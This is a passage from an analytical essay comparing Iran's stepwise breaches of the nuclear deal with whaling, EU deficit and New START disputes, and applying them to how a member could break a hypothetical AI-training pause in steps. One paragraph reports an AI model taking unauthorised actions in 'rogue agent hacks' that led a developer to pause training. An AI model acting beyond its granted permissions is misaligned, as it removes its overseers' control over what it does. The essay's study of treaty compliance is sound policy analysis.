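The IAEA board had found Iran in non-compliance before. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC* mentions a resolution of 12 June 2025, and the Arms Control Association reports another finding in June 2026, after Iran had refused access to the bombed sites for a year. Iran's ambassador said in September that the strikes had made safe access "materially impossible".

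The 2006 referral led to the UN sanctions that the 2015 deal suspended. The new referral will probably have less effect, because Russia and China voted against it and can veto any new resolution, and snapback has already restored the old sanctions.

Since the strikes, Iran has tried to use access for inspectors as leverage. President Masoud Pezeshkian said in September that Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. By November Iran was telling the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that inspections could not resume until the American military threat ended. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, proposed that Iran readmit inspectors gradually, hoping to build confidence for a wider agreement. But Iran would have to move first, while the United States kept up its blockade and could attack again.

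By early December 2026 the United States and Iran were no closer to an agreement. On 1 December Trump said that the United States no longer needed one and called the blockade an effective way to press Iran, according to CBS News' *Iran vows to break stalemate in 9-month war*. Iran had closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the Gulf's oil reaches the world market. On 4 December its top security official, Mohsen Rezaei, said that Iran's seven conditions for reopening the strait were not negotiable, CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* reported. By then the US military had redirected at least 163 vessels.

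Iran was still trying to secure the oil exports it had demanded in 2019. The speaker of its parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, said that if Iran could not export oil from the Gulf, nobody else would. Brewer and Tabatabai had seen a similar message in the tanker attacks of 2019. Iran's main enrichment plants had been bombed, so it now relied mostly on the Strait of Hormuz for leverage.

### Whether the tactic failed from the start

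Judged by Iran's own demands, graduated noncompliance failed in 2019 and 2020. Brewer and Tabatabai reached their verdict after only seven months and four steps, and they qualified it with "so far" because it could still have succeeded later. But the fifth step and another year of growing stockpiles brought no relief on oil or banking either.

Even if Iran's tactic failed, it may have been worth trying. The main alternative was to keep complying, which Smetana thinks would have carried little risk to Iran's security in the short run but would have made the government look weak while the sanctions continued. Iran had already waited a year and gained nothing.

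The first steps also seem to have done Iran fairly little harm. The United States added sanctions, but the most damaging ones were already in force. The E3 complained but did not take the complaint as far as the Security Council. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that Iran valued sanctions relief at 100 and saw a one-in-ten chance of getting it this way. The steps would then have been worth taking if the harm to Iran was less than 10. They could therefore have been a reasonable bet even though they did not win sanctions relief.

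The bet looks worse over a longer period. If Iran had kept to the limits until October 2025, the E3 would have had no breach to complain about, and snapback would have expired. Its breaches gave the E3 a reason to use snapback, and Iran could remove that reason only by returning to compliance before the deadline. In 2019 the deadline was six years away, and Iran may have expected to settle the dispute long before then.

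### Whether Iran rebuilt its bargaining chips

A more favourable reading is that Iran was preparing for later negotiations. By early 2016 it had given up most of its enriched uranium and centrifuges in exchange for sanctions relief. When the United States reimposed its sanctions, Iran had little left to trade. If it built up its uranium and centrifuges again, it could offer to give them up a second time. Iran also had reason to expect interest in such an offer, because many of the Democrats running for president in 2020 had promised to return to the deal.

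Some later events support this, as the United States evidently wanted what Iran had. In February 2021 the Arms Control Association proposed that the United States restore the waivers for reactor fuel, and perhaps buy some of Iran's heavy water, to help Iran return to the limits. In 2025 Iran offered to give up its highly enriched uranium and extra centrifuges. By November 2026 talks had stalled over the uranium, according to Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026).

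But Iran never exchanged these bargaining chips for lasting relief. In 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment plants instead of offering it relief for limiting them. Iran had also produced the chips that mattered most in 2025, above all the uranium enriched to 60%, after the period of limited steps. The uranium it had accumulated by the end of 2020 was reactor-grade at most, and Iran could at best have hoped to regain the 2015 terms by giving it up. The idea that Iran was collecting bargaining chips therefore explains what it may have wanted better than what it achieved.

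Since the strikes, the uranium has also become harder to trade. If Iran agreed to hand over all its 60% uranium and delivered 300 kg, it could say that the bombing had destroyed or buried the rest. The other side would struggle to tell whether this was true or Iran had kept 140 kg. Before June 2025, inspectors could have checked the delivery against their own measurements.

### Whether Iran went too far

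Smetana concludes that Iran "overplayed its hand" by taking enrichment too far. He applies Volpe's theory of a sweet spot between too little nuclear capability and too much. By mid-2025 Iran could have produced enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb within days, and few could doubt the threat. Smetana thinks Iran believed it was also showing enough restraint by offering to give up most of what it had built, but in his view it still missed the sweet spot.

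Two parts of Smetana's account make this verdict less certain. He believes the two sides would probably have reached a deal in June 2025 if the United States had dropped its demand for zero enrichment. If so, Iran's promise was believable enough for at least some American negotiators, and the talks failed because the American terms changed. He also says Iran underestimated how determined Israel was to attack. Israel's opposition was much older than the 60% uranium, and Netanyahu had been warning of an imminent Iranian bomb for decades.

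These points are consistent with Smetana's verdict if Iran's short breakout time helped advocates of zero enrichment persuade Trump. That is plausible, because it is easier to argue against any enrichment when the other side is days from weapons-grade material. But those advocates might have made the same demand of a smaller programme. The evidence shows that Iran's large programme did not protect it and gave its opponents a strong argument, but not that a smaller one would have brought Iran a deal.

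*What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* gives a more detailed account of how the programme turned from an asset into a liability. It focuses on the regional conflict between October 2023 and January 2025, so it does not test the steps of 2019 and 2020. The article finds that until about April 2024, Iran's ability to build a bomb quickly seems to have helped it, probably by discouraging the United States from responding more strongly to attacks by armed groups that Iran supported and from pressing Iran harder in international bodies. During the rest of 2024, Iran's allies and conventional forces grew weaker. Its leaders probably came to see the programme as more important to their security, but also as something that might attract an attack.

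This supports Smetana's point that more capability did not keep bringing more benefit. But the purpose of Iran's programme had changed from making others restore its trade in 2019 to mainly deterring attack in 2023 and 2024, when its officials threatened for the first time to build nuclear weapons if others crossed certain lines. A programme might be useful in negotiations even if it fails to prevent an attack, or prevent an attack even if it is not useful in negotiations.

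The article also weakens the idea that there is one safe level of capability. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann argues that a state can deter others without a bomb if it can produce the material for one, has a great deal at stake, and has a programme that is not clearly meant for weapons. According to the article, Iran arguably met all three conditions and was attacked anyway. Iran had long relied on its missiles and on allied groups such as Hezbollah to deter strikes on its nuclear sites. As these grew weaker in 2024, keeping the same nuclear programme became more dangerous for Iran.

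### Whether Iran pressed the wrong governments

The easiest explanation for Iran's failure in 2019 and 2020 is that it gave its deadlines to the Europeans, Russia and China, while the sanctions that hurt it were American. Brewer and Tabatabai describe the Europeans as unhappy with US policy but unable to counter it.

The Europeans were much better able to punish Iran than to reward it. Any one of them could start the process that would restore UN sanctions, but even together they could not lift the American ones. This made them poor targets for Iran's tactic, because each new breach gave them more reason to restore UN sanctions but did not help them provide the relief Iran wanted. The breaches did not change American policy either, since Trump kept up his campaign for the rest of his first term.

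The Europeans' inability to meet Iran's demands best explains why the early steps failed. It does not explain why Iran failed again in 2025, when it was negotiating with the United States, which could lift its own sanctions. Iran also needed its target to prefer a deal to the alternatives, including an attack. The change in American terms, Israel's determination and the size of Iran's programme all mattered in 2025, but their separate effects are hard to measure.

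### What each period can account for

The limited steps of 2019 and 2020 contributed indirectly to the later escalation but did not make it inevitable. Iran stayed at 4.5% enrichment for about 18 months, and the law that ended this restraint followed the killing of Fakhrizadeh. Iran also already knew how to enrich to 20%, because it had done so before the deal. But Smetana argues that when the small steps failed to change US policy, Iran had to choose between backing down and going further. Because of those steps, Iran was also running newer centrifuges and enriching at Fordow again, which made going further easier.

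The strikes of June 2025 had much more to do with the later period than with the steps of 2019–2020. Neither Israel nor the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in 2019 or 2020, even when the stockpile had reached 12 times the limit. But the 60% uranium does not explain the timing on its own, because Iran had been making it since 2021. Smetana believes Israel would probably have struck in 2024 if President Joe Biden had not pressed it to hold back. The attack therefore also depended on who was in the White House and on the weakening of Iran's allies.

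Both periods contributed to the return of UN sanctions. The breaches of 2019 and 2020 gave the E3 grounds for a complaint, but in 2020 they chose not to take it to the Security Council. By 2025 the breaches were much larger, and the E3 were about to lose the power to use snapback.

The war of 2026 is the hardest event to attribute. Trump has said that its purpose was to prevent Iran from building a nuclear weapon, but he had also claimed that the strikes of 2025 "obliterated" the programme. When the war began, Iran had kept inspectors out of the bombed sites for months, so other governments could not check how much of the programme had survived. That uncertainty came from the strikes and Iran's response to them. So did the board's referral of September 2026, since it concerned access that Iran had still allowed before June 2025.

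## Members that broke a limit in order to change it

Iran wanted its agreement restored, whereas a member opposed to a pause on AI training would want the agreement revised. Norway and Japan spent decades demanding changes to the rules on commercial whaling. France and Germany exceeded the EU's limit on budget deficits shortly before the EU relaxed its rules. In 2023 Russia suspended a nuclear arms treaty while promising to respect its numerical limits. Not all of these governments broke a rule in order to change it, and some did not break any.

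### The whaling moratorium

The members of the International Whaling Commission are the governments that have joined a 1946 convention on whaling. The Commission sets catch limits in an annex called the Schedule, and changing it takes three-quarters of the votes cast. On 23 July 1982 the Commission adopted a worldwide moratorium on commercial whaling by 25 votes to 7, with five abstentions, according to EBSCO's *International Whaling Ban Goes into Effect*. Abstentions did not count, so 24 votes would have been enough. Eight members still had whaling industries, and all but Spain voted against the moratorium.

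The new paragraph, in the International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention*, imposed a moratorium by setting commercial catch limits for all stocks at zero from the 1985/86 open-sea season and the 1986 coastal season. It also required the Commission to keep the moratorium under review using the best scientific advice, to assess its effects by 1990, and to consider other limits.

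Under the convention, a change to the Schedule does not bind a member that objects within 90 days. Norway, Japan and the Soviet Union used this right. In the moratorium's first Antarctic season, Japan took 1,941 minke whales and the Soviet Union took 3,028, according to the International Whaling Commission's *Total catches*. The Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule to the International Convention* (1985) records that Japan also asked it to state in a footnote that the zero limits did not bind governments with standing objections.

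Under American pressure, Japan soon agreed to withdraw its objection to avoid a cut in its fishing quotas in American waters. US law provided for such cuts against countries that undermined the Commission's work. Japan ended its commercial hunt in 1988. By then it had begun to catch whales under special permits, which the convention lets each government issue for scientific research.

Norway stopped its commercial hunt after the 1987 season but kept its objection. Meanwhile the Commission's scientists developed a method for calculating safe catch limits, and the Commission refused to set a quota with it. Iceland left in protest in 1992. In 1993 Norway announced that it would hunt minke whales again, with a quota of 296, according to EBSCO's *Norway Resumes Whaling in Defiance of International Ban*. The Commission approved the scientists' method in 1994 but did not put it into the Schedule.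 According to the *International Whaling Commission Fact Sheet* (2013), the method was one part of the rules that whalers would have to follow once the moratorium ended. The members never agreed on the rest. Norway and Japan could therefore complain that the majority had promised a review, received an answer from its own scientists, and then asked for more rules.

### Lawful whaling and breach

The Commission's list *Total catches since 1986* sorts whales by the legal basis on which a country killed them. Apart from subsistence hunting by indigenous communities, the main categories are these.

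| Basis | Who has used it | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Objection | Norway; at first also Japan and the Soviet Union | Lawful, because the zero limit does not bind a state that objected in time |
| Reservation | Iceland, which rejoined in 2002 | Iceland claims the same freedom as Norway; some members dispute the reservation |
| Special permit | Mainly Japan | Lawful only if the hunt is for scientific research |
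| Infraction | Various members | Breach |
| Non-membership | Japan since July 2019 | The moratorium no longer applies |

Norway thus hunts whales under an escape clause. The International Whaling Commission's *Annual Report 1998* describes the hunt as whaling under two objections, a 1982 objection to the zero limits and a 1985 objection to the protected status of the whales Norway hunts. In the Commission's *Resolution 1998-1* (1998), the majority complained that Norway had raised its quota again after three earlier resolutions had called on it to stop. The majority also restated its view that nobody should hunt whales commercially while the moratorium was in force. But it could only call on Norway to comply, because Norway had broken no rule that bound it.

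Japan's position was weaker because it had no formal objection to the moratorium in place, so its whaling was legal only if it was research. Australia sued Japan at the International Court of Justice, which ruled on 31 March 2014, by twelve votes to four, that Japan's permits for its Antarctic programme were not "for purposes of scientific research". The Court found that the programme's design and the number of whales it planned to kill were not reasonable in relation to its stated aims. Japan had therefore broken the moratorium. It revoked the permits as ordered and cancelled its next Antarctic hunt, then started a new research programme there in late 2015.

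Part of Japan's whaling was therefore a breach, but it was not graduated noncompliance, because Japan never said that it was exceeding a limit to make the other members change it, or that it would stop if they did. Japan said that it was doing science, which gave it some legal cover for almost thirty years. But this also meant Japan could not openly offer to give up the hunt in exchange for a quota without admitting what the hunt was for.

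### Whether the whalers moved the majority

Three votes show how far opinion in the Commission shifted.

| Vote | For whaling | Against | Share for whaling | Votes needed to end the moratorium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982, adopting the moratorium | 7 | 25 | 22% | – |
| 2006, calling it "no longer necessary" | 33 | 32 | 51% | 49 of 65 |
| 2018, Japan's proposal to resume commercial whaling | 27 | 41 | 40% | 51 of 68 |

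The 2006 figures come from *Another Close Call*. The resolution that year needed only a simple majority, but it could not change the Schedule. Its supporters were 16 votes short of the number needed to do that, and they never came as close again.

The rise from 22% to 51% came mainly from new members that voted with the whaling states. In 1982, 37 governments voted or abstained, and by 2006 the Commission had roughly doubled in size. Supporters and opponents of whaling had both encouraged friendly states to join. Critics accused Japan of winning small states' votes with development aid, which Japan denied. There is little sign that governments that had supported the moratorium changed their minds because Norway and Japan kept hunting. Norway's growing quotas drew a critical resolution every year from 1995 to 1998.

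Japan also tried restraint, which achieved no more than hunting had. For years it had asked for a small catch for four of its coastal communities as temporary relief from the moratorium. It did not press this request to a vote during talks on a general compromise, which failed in 2010. According to a Commission press release of July 2011, Japan told the Commission that year that it had held back in a spirit of cooperation and was disappointed with the outcome.

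In September 2018 Japan proposed commercial catch limits for plentiful stocks and an easier way to change the Schedule. It lost the vote, gave notice in December, and left the Commission on 30 June 2019. The next day it resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. It also stopped hunting in the Antarctic, because it had relied on the convention's research permits to hunt there legally and was no longer a party.

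The whaling states had much more success catching whales than changing the rule. Norway killed nearly 12,000 minke whales between 1986 and 2014, including 736 in 2014, its highest annual catch in those years. In *End Commercial Whaling* (2024), the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, counts more than 44,000 whales killed by Japan, Norway and Iceland between 1986 and August 2024. Unlike Iran, a whaling state gets part of what it wants every time it breaks or avoids the limit.

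The majority also got most of what it wanted. According to Statista's *Whaling No End in Sight*, countries reported 1,213 whales killed in 2023, including subsistence catches, compared with 6,718 in 1986. Both sides could accept this result, which may be why it lasted. The right to object may even have protected the moratorium, because it let Norway hunt without winning a vote or leaving.

### France, Germany and the 3% limit

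The EU's treaties limit a member's annual budget deficit to 3% of gross domestic product (GDP). A 1997 agreement, the Stability and Growth Pact, added deadlines for members that exceed the limit. At each stage of the procedure, the European Commission, the EU's executive, recommends a measure, and the Council, which consists of national ministers, votes on it. The last stage is a fine.

France and Germany exceeded the limit from 2002, and by 2003 their deficits were around 4%. The Council found both deficits excessive and set deadlines for correcting them. After the deadlines passed, the European Commission recommended that the Council declare the two governments' measures inadequate and give them formal notice, the last stage before penalties. On 25 November 2003 the proposals failed to win the required majority, according to the European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court of Justice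 in Case C-27/04* (2004). The Council instead adopted conclusions that day that put both procedures on hold. It welcomed the two states' public commitment to bring their deficits below 3% in 2005, as Mondaq's *ECJ Overturns Council Suspension of Deficit Proceedings Against Germany and France* (2004) reports.

The European Commission sued, and on 13 July 2004 the Court annulled the conclusions. The ministers had made the suspension depend on promises by France and Germany, so they would have judged the two states by those promises in future instead of by the Council's recommendations. They had also changed the recommendations without a new proposal from the Commission, and under the wrong voting rules. But the Court would not annul the failed vote. When a proposal does not get enough votes, the Council has made no decision, so a court has nothing to annul and the procedure can stall.

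Ministers had lost the case but kept their most important power. Daniel Gros, who directed a Brussels research centre, told Voice of America that the Council still had the last word on fines, although it could no longer choose its own procedure. *Commission go-slow over budget deficits* (King, 2004) noted that the ruling allowed new recommendations against the two states but seemed to leave the Council free to ignore them. The European Commission put off further recommendations until the autumn, and in December 2004 decided that none were needed for the time being.

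The ruling also spurred further debate about reforming the pact, as Benoit and Parker (2004) reported in the Financial Times. EU leaders agreed on a reform in March 2005, and new regulations followed in June. The reform kept the 3% figure, but it let ministers excuse a deficit above it in more circumstances and gave governments more time to correct one.

### How much the breach did and how much size did

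France and Germany got a looser rule within about three years of first breaking the old one, so of the three cases, theirs came closest to success. It was also the least deliberate, since neither government ran a deficit to force a reform and both promised to return to the limit. Their deficits grew because their economies were weak and the governments did not want to cut spending or raise taxes enough to compensate.

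The breach mattered because it forced the EU to deal with a disputed rule, which it could leave alone while every large member's deficit was under 3%. Once two of them went over, the Council had to punish them, ignore its own deadlines or change the rule. It tried ignoring the deadlines, and the Court made that harder. But the rule had critics before the Council opened a procedure against either country. Romano Prodi, then president of the European Commission, called the pact "stupid" in October 2002. Some reform might have come without the breach, though probably later.

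Large states had more power to block a notice because votes were weighted by size. Only states that used the euro could vote on giving notice, and the state in question could not vote. In Germany's case this left 60 votes. The proposal needed 40 to pass, so 21 were enough to block it. France held 10 votes, while Luxembourg held two. Germany also held 10 in France's case. Two large states in breach at the same time could therefore help protect each other, but they still needed votes from other states.

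In February 2005 the Council gave Greece, a smaller state, the formal notice that France and Germany had avoided. The comparison is imperfect because Greece had also reported false deficit figures for years, which gave the other members a separate reason to be strict. Still, it suggests that breaking the 3% limit did not by itself protect a government from formal notice. France and Germany's breach put reform on the agenda, and their influence kept them from being punished before the reform came. A small state that broke the limit alone could have expected to create less pressure for reform and to have no such protection.

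### Russia's suspension of New START

New START, a 2010 treaty, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, and to 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It also let each side inspect the other's forces and receive regular data about them. Russia refused an American inspection in August 2022, and on 21 February 2023 President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending the treaty but not withdrawing. Russia's Foreign Ministry promised to keep to the numerical limits until the treaty expired, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), an article in the American Journal of International Law.

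According to Interfax's *Decision to suspend New START could be reversible*, the ministry said the suspension "could be reversible" if Washington showed political will and worked for a general de-escalation. Putin also wanted the treaty to take account of British and French nuclear weapons, TASS reported. PISM's *Russia Suspends the New START Treaty* (2023), from a Polish research institute, judged that Russia was trying to force concessions over Ukraine. These demands went far beyond the treaty, and Russia did not say how many of them had to be met, or how fully, for it to reverse the suspension.

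Unlike Iran, Russia promised to keep the limits but stopped the inspections, so the promise was hard to check and Russia could not get credit for keeping it. Russia's last declaration, in September 2022, listed 1,549 warheads, one below the limit. In its *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), the US State Department was highly confident that Russia had not gone far over the limits in 2024, but said that it might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of the year.

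The United States answered with four countermeasures, which the State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) calls proportionate and reversible. It stopped sending its twice-yearly data in March 2023. From June it also blocked Russian inspections and stopped sending missile-test data and notices about the status and location of its weapons. Because the treaty had only two parties, the United States could withhold from Russia what Russia withheld from it without affecting anyone else. Even so, Moscow "refused to change their current course", a US official said in the Arms Control Association's *Russia to Consider U.S. Arms Control Proposal*.

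Neither side persuaded the other. In September 2025 Russia proposed that both countries keep to New START's central limits for one more year. The United States did not respond, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. When Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met on 19 November 2026, they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but announced no arms control talks (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

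### Four points of comparison

These three cases can show which conditions helped or hindered the states involved. They prove little about how often a dissenting member's demand succeeds, because they are so few and were chosen for their likeness to such a demand. They are also famous disputes, which are a poor sample. A government that broke a minor rule and quietly got its way, or gave up after a private warning, would be much harder to find. Iran's first five steps are included for reference.

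| Case | Who could grant the demand | Who was harmed | How visible it was | Penalty available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, 2019–2020 | Mainly the United States, which had left the deal | The other parties, only slightly at first | Inspectors measured it | Snapback, which would probably have ended the deal |
| Whaling | Three-quarters of the members voting | Governments opposed to whaling, at little material cost | Whaling states reported their catches | Resolutions; American trade and fishing measures |
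| EU deficits | The Council, where both states had votes | Other euro states, indirectly | Official statistics showed it | Fines, if enough ministers voted for them |
| New START | The United States, and Britain and France in part | The United States, which lost information | Russia announced it, but hid its forces from inspectors | Matching countermeasures |

In all three new cases, the breach or exemption did too little harm to make the others concede. Norwegian whaling did the Australian and British governments almost no harm beyond angering their voters. Even under New START, a nuclear arms treaty, the State Department did not find that Russia's noncompliance threatened US national security. Doing little harm helps a dissenter avoid punishment, but it also lets the other members wait instead of conceding.

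Breaking a limit openly did not win concessions either. Norway's whale catch was public, and the moratorium stayed. But open figures did limit the disputes. Members of the whaling commission knew that Norway was taking hundreds of minke whales, not thousands, and finance ministers knew that the French deficit was nearer 4% than 10%. Russia gave up this advantage, so the United States had to allow for the possibility that Russian forces had grown.

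The penalties that worked best were those a single government could apply without a vote. In the 1980s, American pressure over fishing quotas made Japan drop its objection to the whaling moratorium, after resolutions of the whaling commission had failed to do so. The effect was limited, since Japan continued its hunt under research permits. The EU's fines were formally harsher, but the offenders' partners could block the vote needed to impose them. The United States could take countermeasures against Russia without anyone's consent, but these failed, perhaps because they withheld only information that Russia had already shown it could do without.

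The whaling and deficit cases differed most in what happened when the members could not agree. The moratorium had no end date, so it stayed in force unless the whaling states won a three-quarters majority to lift it. In the EU, the supporters of enforcement needed the majority, so France and Germany benefited when those supporters fell short. A pause on AI training that lasts until the members vote to end it would put a dissenter in the position of Norway and Japan. A pause that lapses unless the members renew it would give the dissenter an advantage closer to that of France and Germany, and the dissenter might then not need to break the limit.

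## What resuming restricted AI training in steps would consist of

Iran could break the nuclear deal one limit at a time because the deal set several limits and left Iran some of its centrifuges. To do the same, a member of a joint AI project would need limits it could break separately and chips to break them with. No binding pause on AI training exists, so any list of possible steps has to start from proposals for one.

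### What the proposed pauses would restrict

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit, drafted a full treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They want to stop everyone from building AI that far outperforms people at all cognitive tasks until someone can do it safely. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead the coalition and would at first be the only members of its Executive Council.

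The draft sorts training runs by compute. The table's last column is an illustrative calculation for 10,000 chips that each do 4×10^14 useful operations a second.

| Training | Rule in MIRI's draft | Time to reach the upper figure |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed | 42 minutes |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | US and Chinese inspectors must approve the run, which may use only listed methods | 2.9 days |
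| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned | – |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Banned | 7 hours to reach the limit |

Developers usually train a model in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns general patterns from a very large dataset. In post-training, developers adjust the model, often by reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and the training strengthens the behaviour that led to success. The draft sets a lower limit for post-training than for pretraining because the weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) of many powerful models are already public. Governments can no longer stop people from using those models, but they could stop anyone from improving them much.

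These limits are deliberately low because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. The draft also requires members to keep every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, Nvidia AI chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a declared and monitored facility. Members would also have to ban research that makes training much more efficient or chips more powerful. But the chips could stay where they are, in private hands, and keep running existing models.

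A 2026 report proposes a "hardwired pause", which would restrict chips. Three of the researchers behind it, all at the University of California, Berkeley, summarised it in Mint. States would stop producing chips that can train new models but still allow chips that are practical only for inference (running a finished model). Some of the inference chips would have an approved model's weights built permanently into their circuits. As production of inference chips grew, states would phase out the older chips. The researchers think such a pause could last a decade or more.

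Another 2026 proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group. It calls for the United States and China to pause frontier research temporarily, Semafor reported.

### Breach and withdrawal under MIRI's draft

Under the draft, a member that suspects another of a violation first asks for an explanation. The other member has 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it. If the dispute continues, the Executive Council can rule that a violation occurred. It can then require more monitoring, make the violator give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware.

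The Council decides by consensus, so the United States or China could probably block a finding against itself. But any member may take protective actions on its own if it has credible evidence that a state is working towards superintelligence in violation of the agreement. These actions must be necessary and proportionate, and except in emergencies they may come only after milder measures such as sanctions.

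One of the draft's definitions would cause a dissenter more trouble. Under it, unauthorised development beyond the training limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". A run 1% over the limit, about the same proportion by which Iran first exceeded its uranium limit, would therefore count as an attempt to build the superintelligence that the agreement is meant to prevent. Breaking the agreement in steps depends on others treating a small breach as small. The proportionality requirement allows them to do so, but the definition gives them a reason to treat any breach as serious.

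A member that withdrew would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, move its larger chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment to places the Council approved, or make them permanently inoperable. Other members could still take protective actions against it afterwards. Scher and colleagues concede that such barriers are hard to enforce, citing North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons despite sanctions. If the terms held, a dissenter would have good reason to stay in the agreement, as Iran did, but would gain little by threatening to leave, because it would lose the chips it wanted to use.

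### Kinds of training that companies have stopped separately

In the summer of 2026, two AI companies stopped some of their training and continued the rest. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning aimed at preparing models for release. The company also delayed its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that Anthropic then became the second leading developer to reveal such a pause. It had stopped some training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including one in which its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. Anthropic's own post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), describes a narrower pause that covered the riskier reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated settings in which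 a model practises tasks.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that the company had later also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said it wanted time to improve the security of the model's weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. No incident prompted the delay, according to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to safety projects, while its existing models stayed available.

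A developer can therefore stop pretraining or part of its reinforcement learning without shutting everything down. It can restart quickly because the chips, the code and most of the staff are still there. Amodei called six weeks a very substantial delay, since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. By that measure, a member of a paused project that trained for six weeks while the others waited could gain a noticeable lead.

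These pauses were voluntary, however, and the companies reported them themselves. An outside inspector would struggle to apply some of the companies' categories, because whether reinforcement learning prepares a model for release depends on what the developer intends. An inspector can measure how many chips a training run uses and for how long, so a member that wanted others to believe its step was limited would do better to define the step in those terms.

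### A ladder like Iran's

Each of Iran's five steps has a rough counterpart in AI training. The examples use the limits in MIRI's draft.

| Iran's step | AI counterpart | Small first version |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment level | Larger training runs | One run of 1.01×10^24 FLOP |
| Uranium stockpile | More total compute | A second and third run of that size |
| Centrifuge research | Reinforcement learning on existing models, or research on algorithms | One post-training run slightly above 10^23 FLOP, or one published experiment |
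| Enrichment at Fordow | A reopened training site | One data centre switched back from inference to training |
| No limit on centrifuges | No limit on compute | An announcement, with no new training |

A training run of 1.01×10^24 FLOP would be almost entirely symbolic. Unless the member had found much better methods, the resulting model would be weaker than many that anyone can already download. Like Iran's extra 2.2 kg of uranium, the run would show that the member was willing to act, but it wouldn't give the member anything dangerous. But if the members had set the limit near the frontier, at 10^26 FLOP for example, a run slightly over the limit might produce the most capable model in the world.

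Total compute is a weaker counterpart to the stockpile. Iran could feed all its enriched uranium into the same centrifuges and make one bomb from it, but ten models trained with 10^24 FLOP each do not add up to one trained with 10^25. The ten runs would mainly be useful as experiments, which researchers could compare to learn which methods work best. MIRI's draft also limits the size of each run but not the sum of all runs, so a pause would need a cap on total compute before a member could exceed it as a separate step.

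Reinforcement learning may be the most useful step for its size, because the member would start with a model that is already powerful. The 10,000 chips in the example would pass the draft's limit in seven hours. Research on algorithms could need even less computing power and would make every later run more effective. Such research resembles Iran's work on new centrifuges, which attracted less attention than Fordow but may have mattered more.

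Reopening a site would be more conspicuous. Under MIRI's draft, the chips would already be there running existing models, so the member could resume training without building anything, as Iran did when it resumed enrichment at Fordow. Declaring that no limit applied any longer would change nothing physically at first, but it would leave the other members unsure how far this one meant to go.

### Training time and breakout time

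Chips take the place of centrifuges in the arithmetic of a training run:

time for a run ≈ compute required ÷ (number of chips × useful operations each does in a second)

The figure of 4×10^14 useful operations a second per chip is an assumption. It is about 40% of an H100's top speed, to allow for the time chips in a large run spend waiting for data. At this rate, 10,000 chips do about 10^25 FLOP in 30 days, ten times the limit in MIRI's draft. A run of 5×10^26 FLOP, 500 times the limit, would take 100,000 chips about 145 days.

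Iran took 16 months to go from first exceeding the limit on its uranium stockpile to holding twelve times the limit. A member with 10,000 chips could exceed a limit on training by a similar factor in about five weeks. It could use fewer chips or stop at a total it had announced, but the other members would know how fast it could continue.

Breakout time is harder to calculate for AI. Scher and colleagues use the term for the time between a group's first attempt to create superintelligence and its success. Analysts could calculate how much work Iran had left because they knew roughly how much weapons-grade uranium a bomb needed, but nobody knows how much work remains to create superintelligence.

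Suppose that 5×10^26 FLOP were enough to train a dangerous system. The 100,000 chips could then train one in 145 days. If the true figure were ten times lower, training would take about two weeks, and if it were ten times higher, about four years. These times range from far below the JCPOA's twelve months to far above it, and inspectors could not narrow the range by measuring the chips more carefully.

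The answer also changes over time. Uranium enriched to 60% is equally close to weapons-grade whoever made it, and it will be no closer next year. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given AI capability has fallen by about two-thirds each year. If that continued, the 145-day run would take 48 days after one year of research and 16 days after two. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

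Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but they chose to limit compute because no one can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. A member that announced a run of 10^25 FLOP could therefore promise how much compute it would use, but not how capable the model would be. Iran could promise both the amount of uranium and its enrichment level, and everyone knew how these affected its ability to build a bomb.

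The September 2026 essay *AI breakout time* applies the JCPOA's design to a pause. It proposes choosing a limit that would leave a violator at least two to three years away from dangerous capabilities. The essay argues that this margin should leave at least one year to react even if the estimate is badly wrong. Achieving this margin might require members to destroy the weights of some existing models, including OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6.

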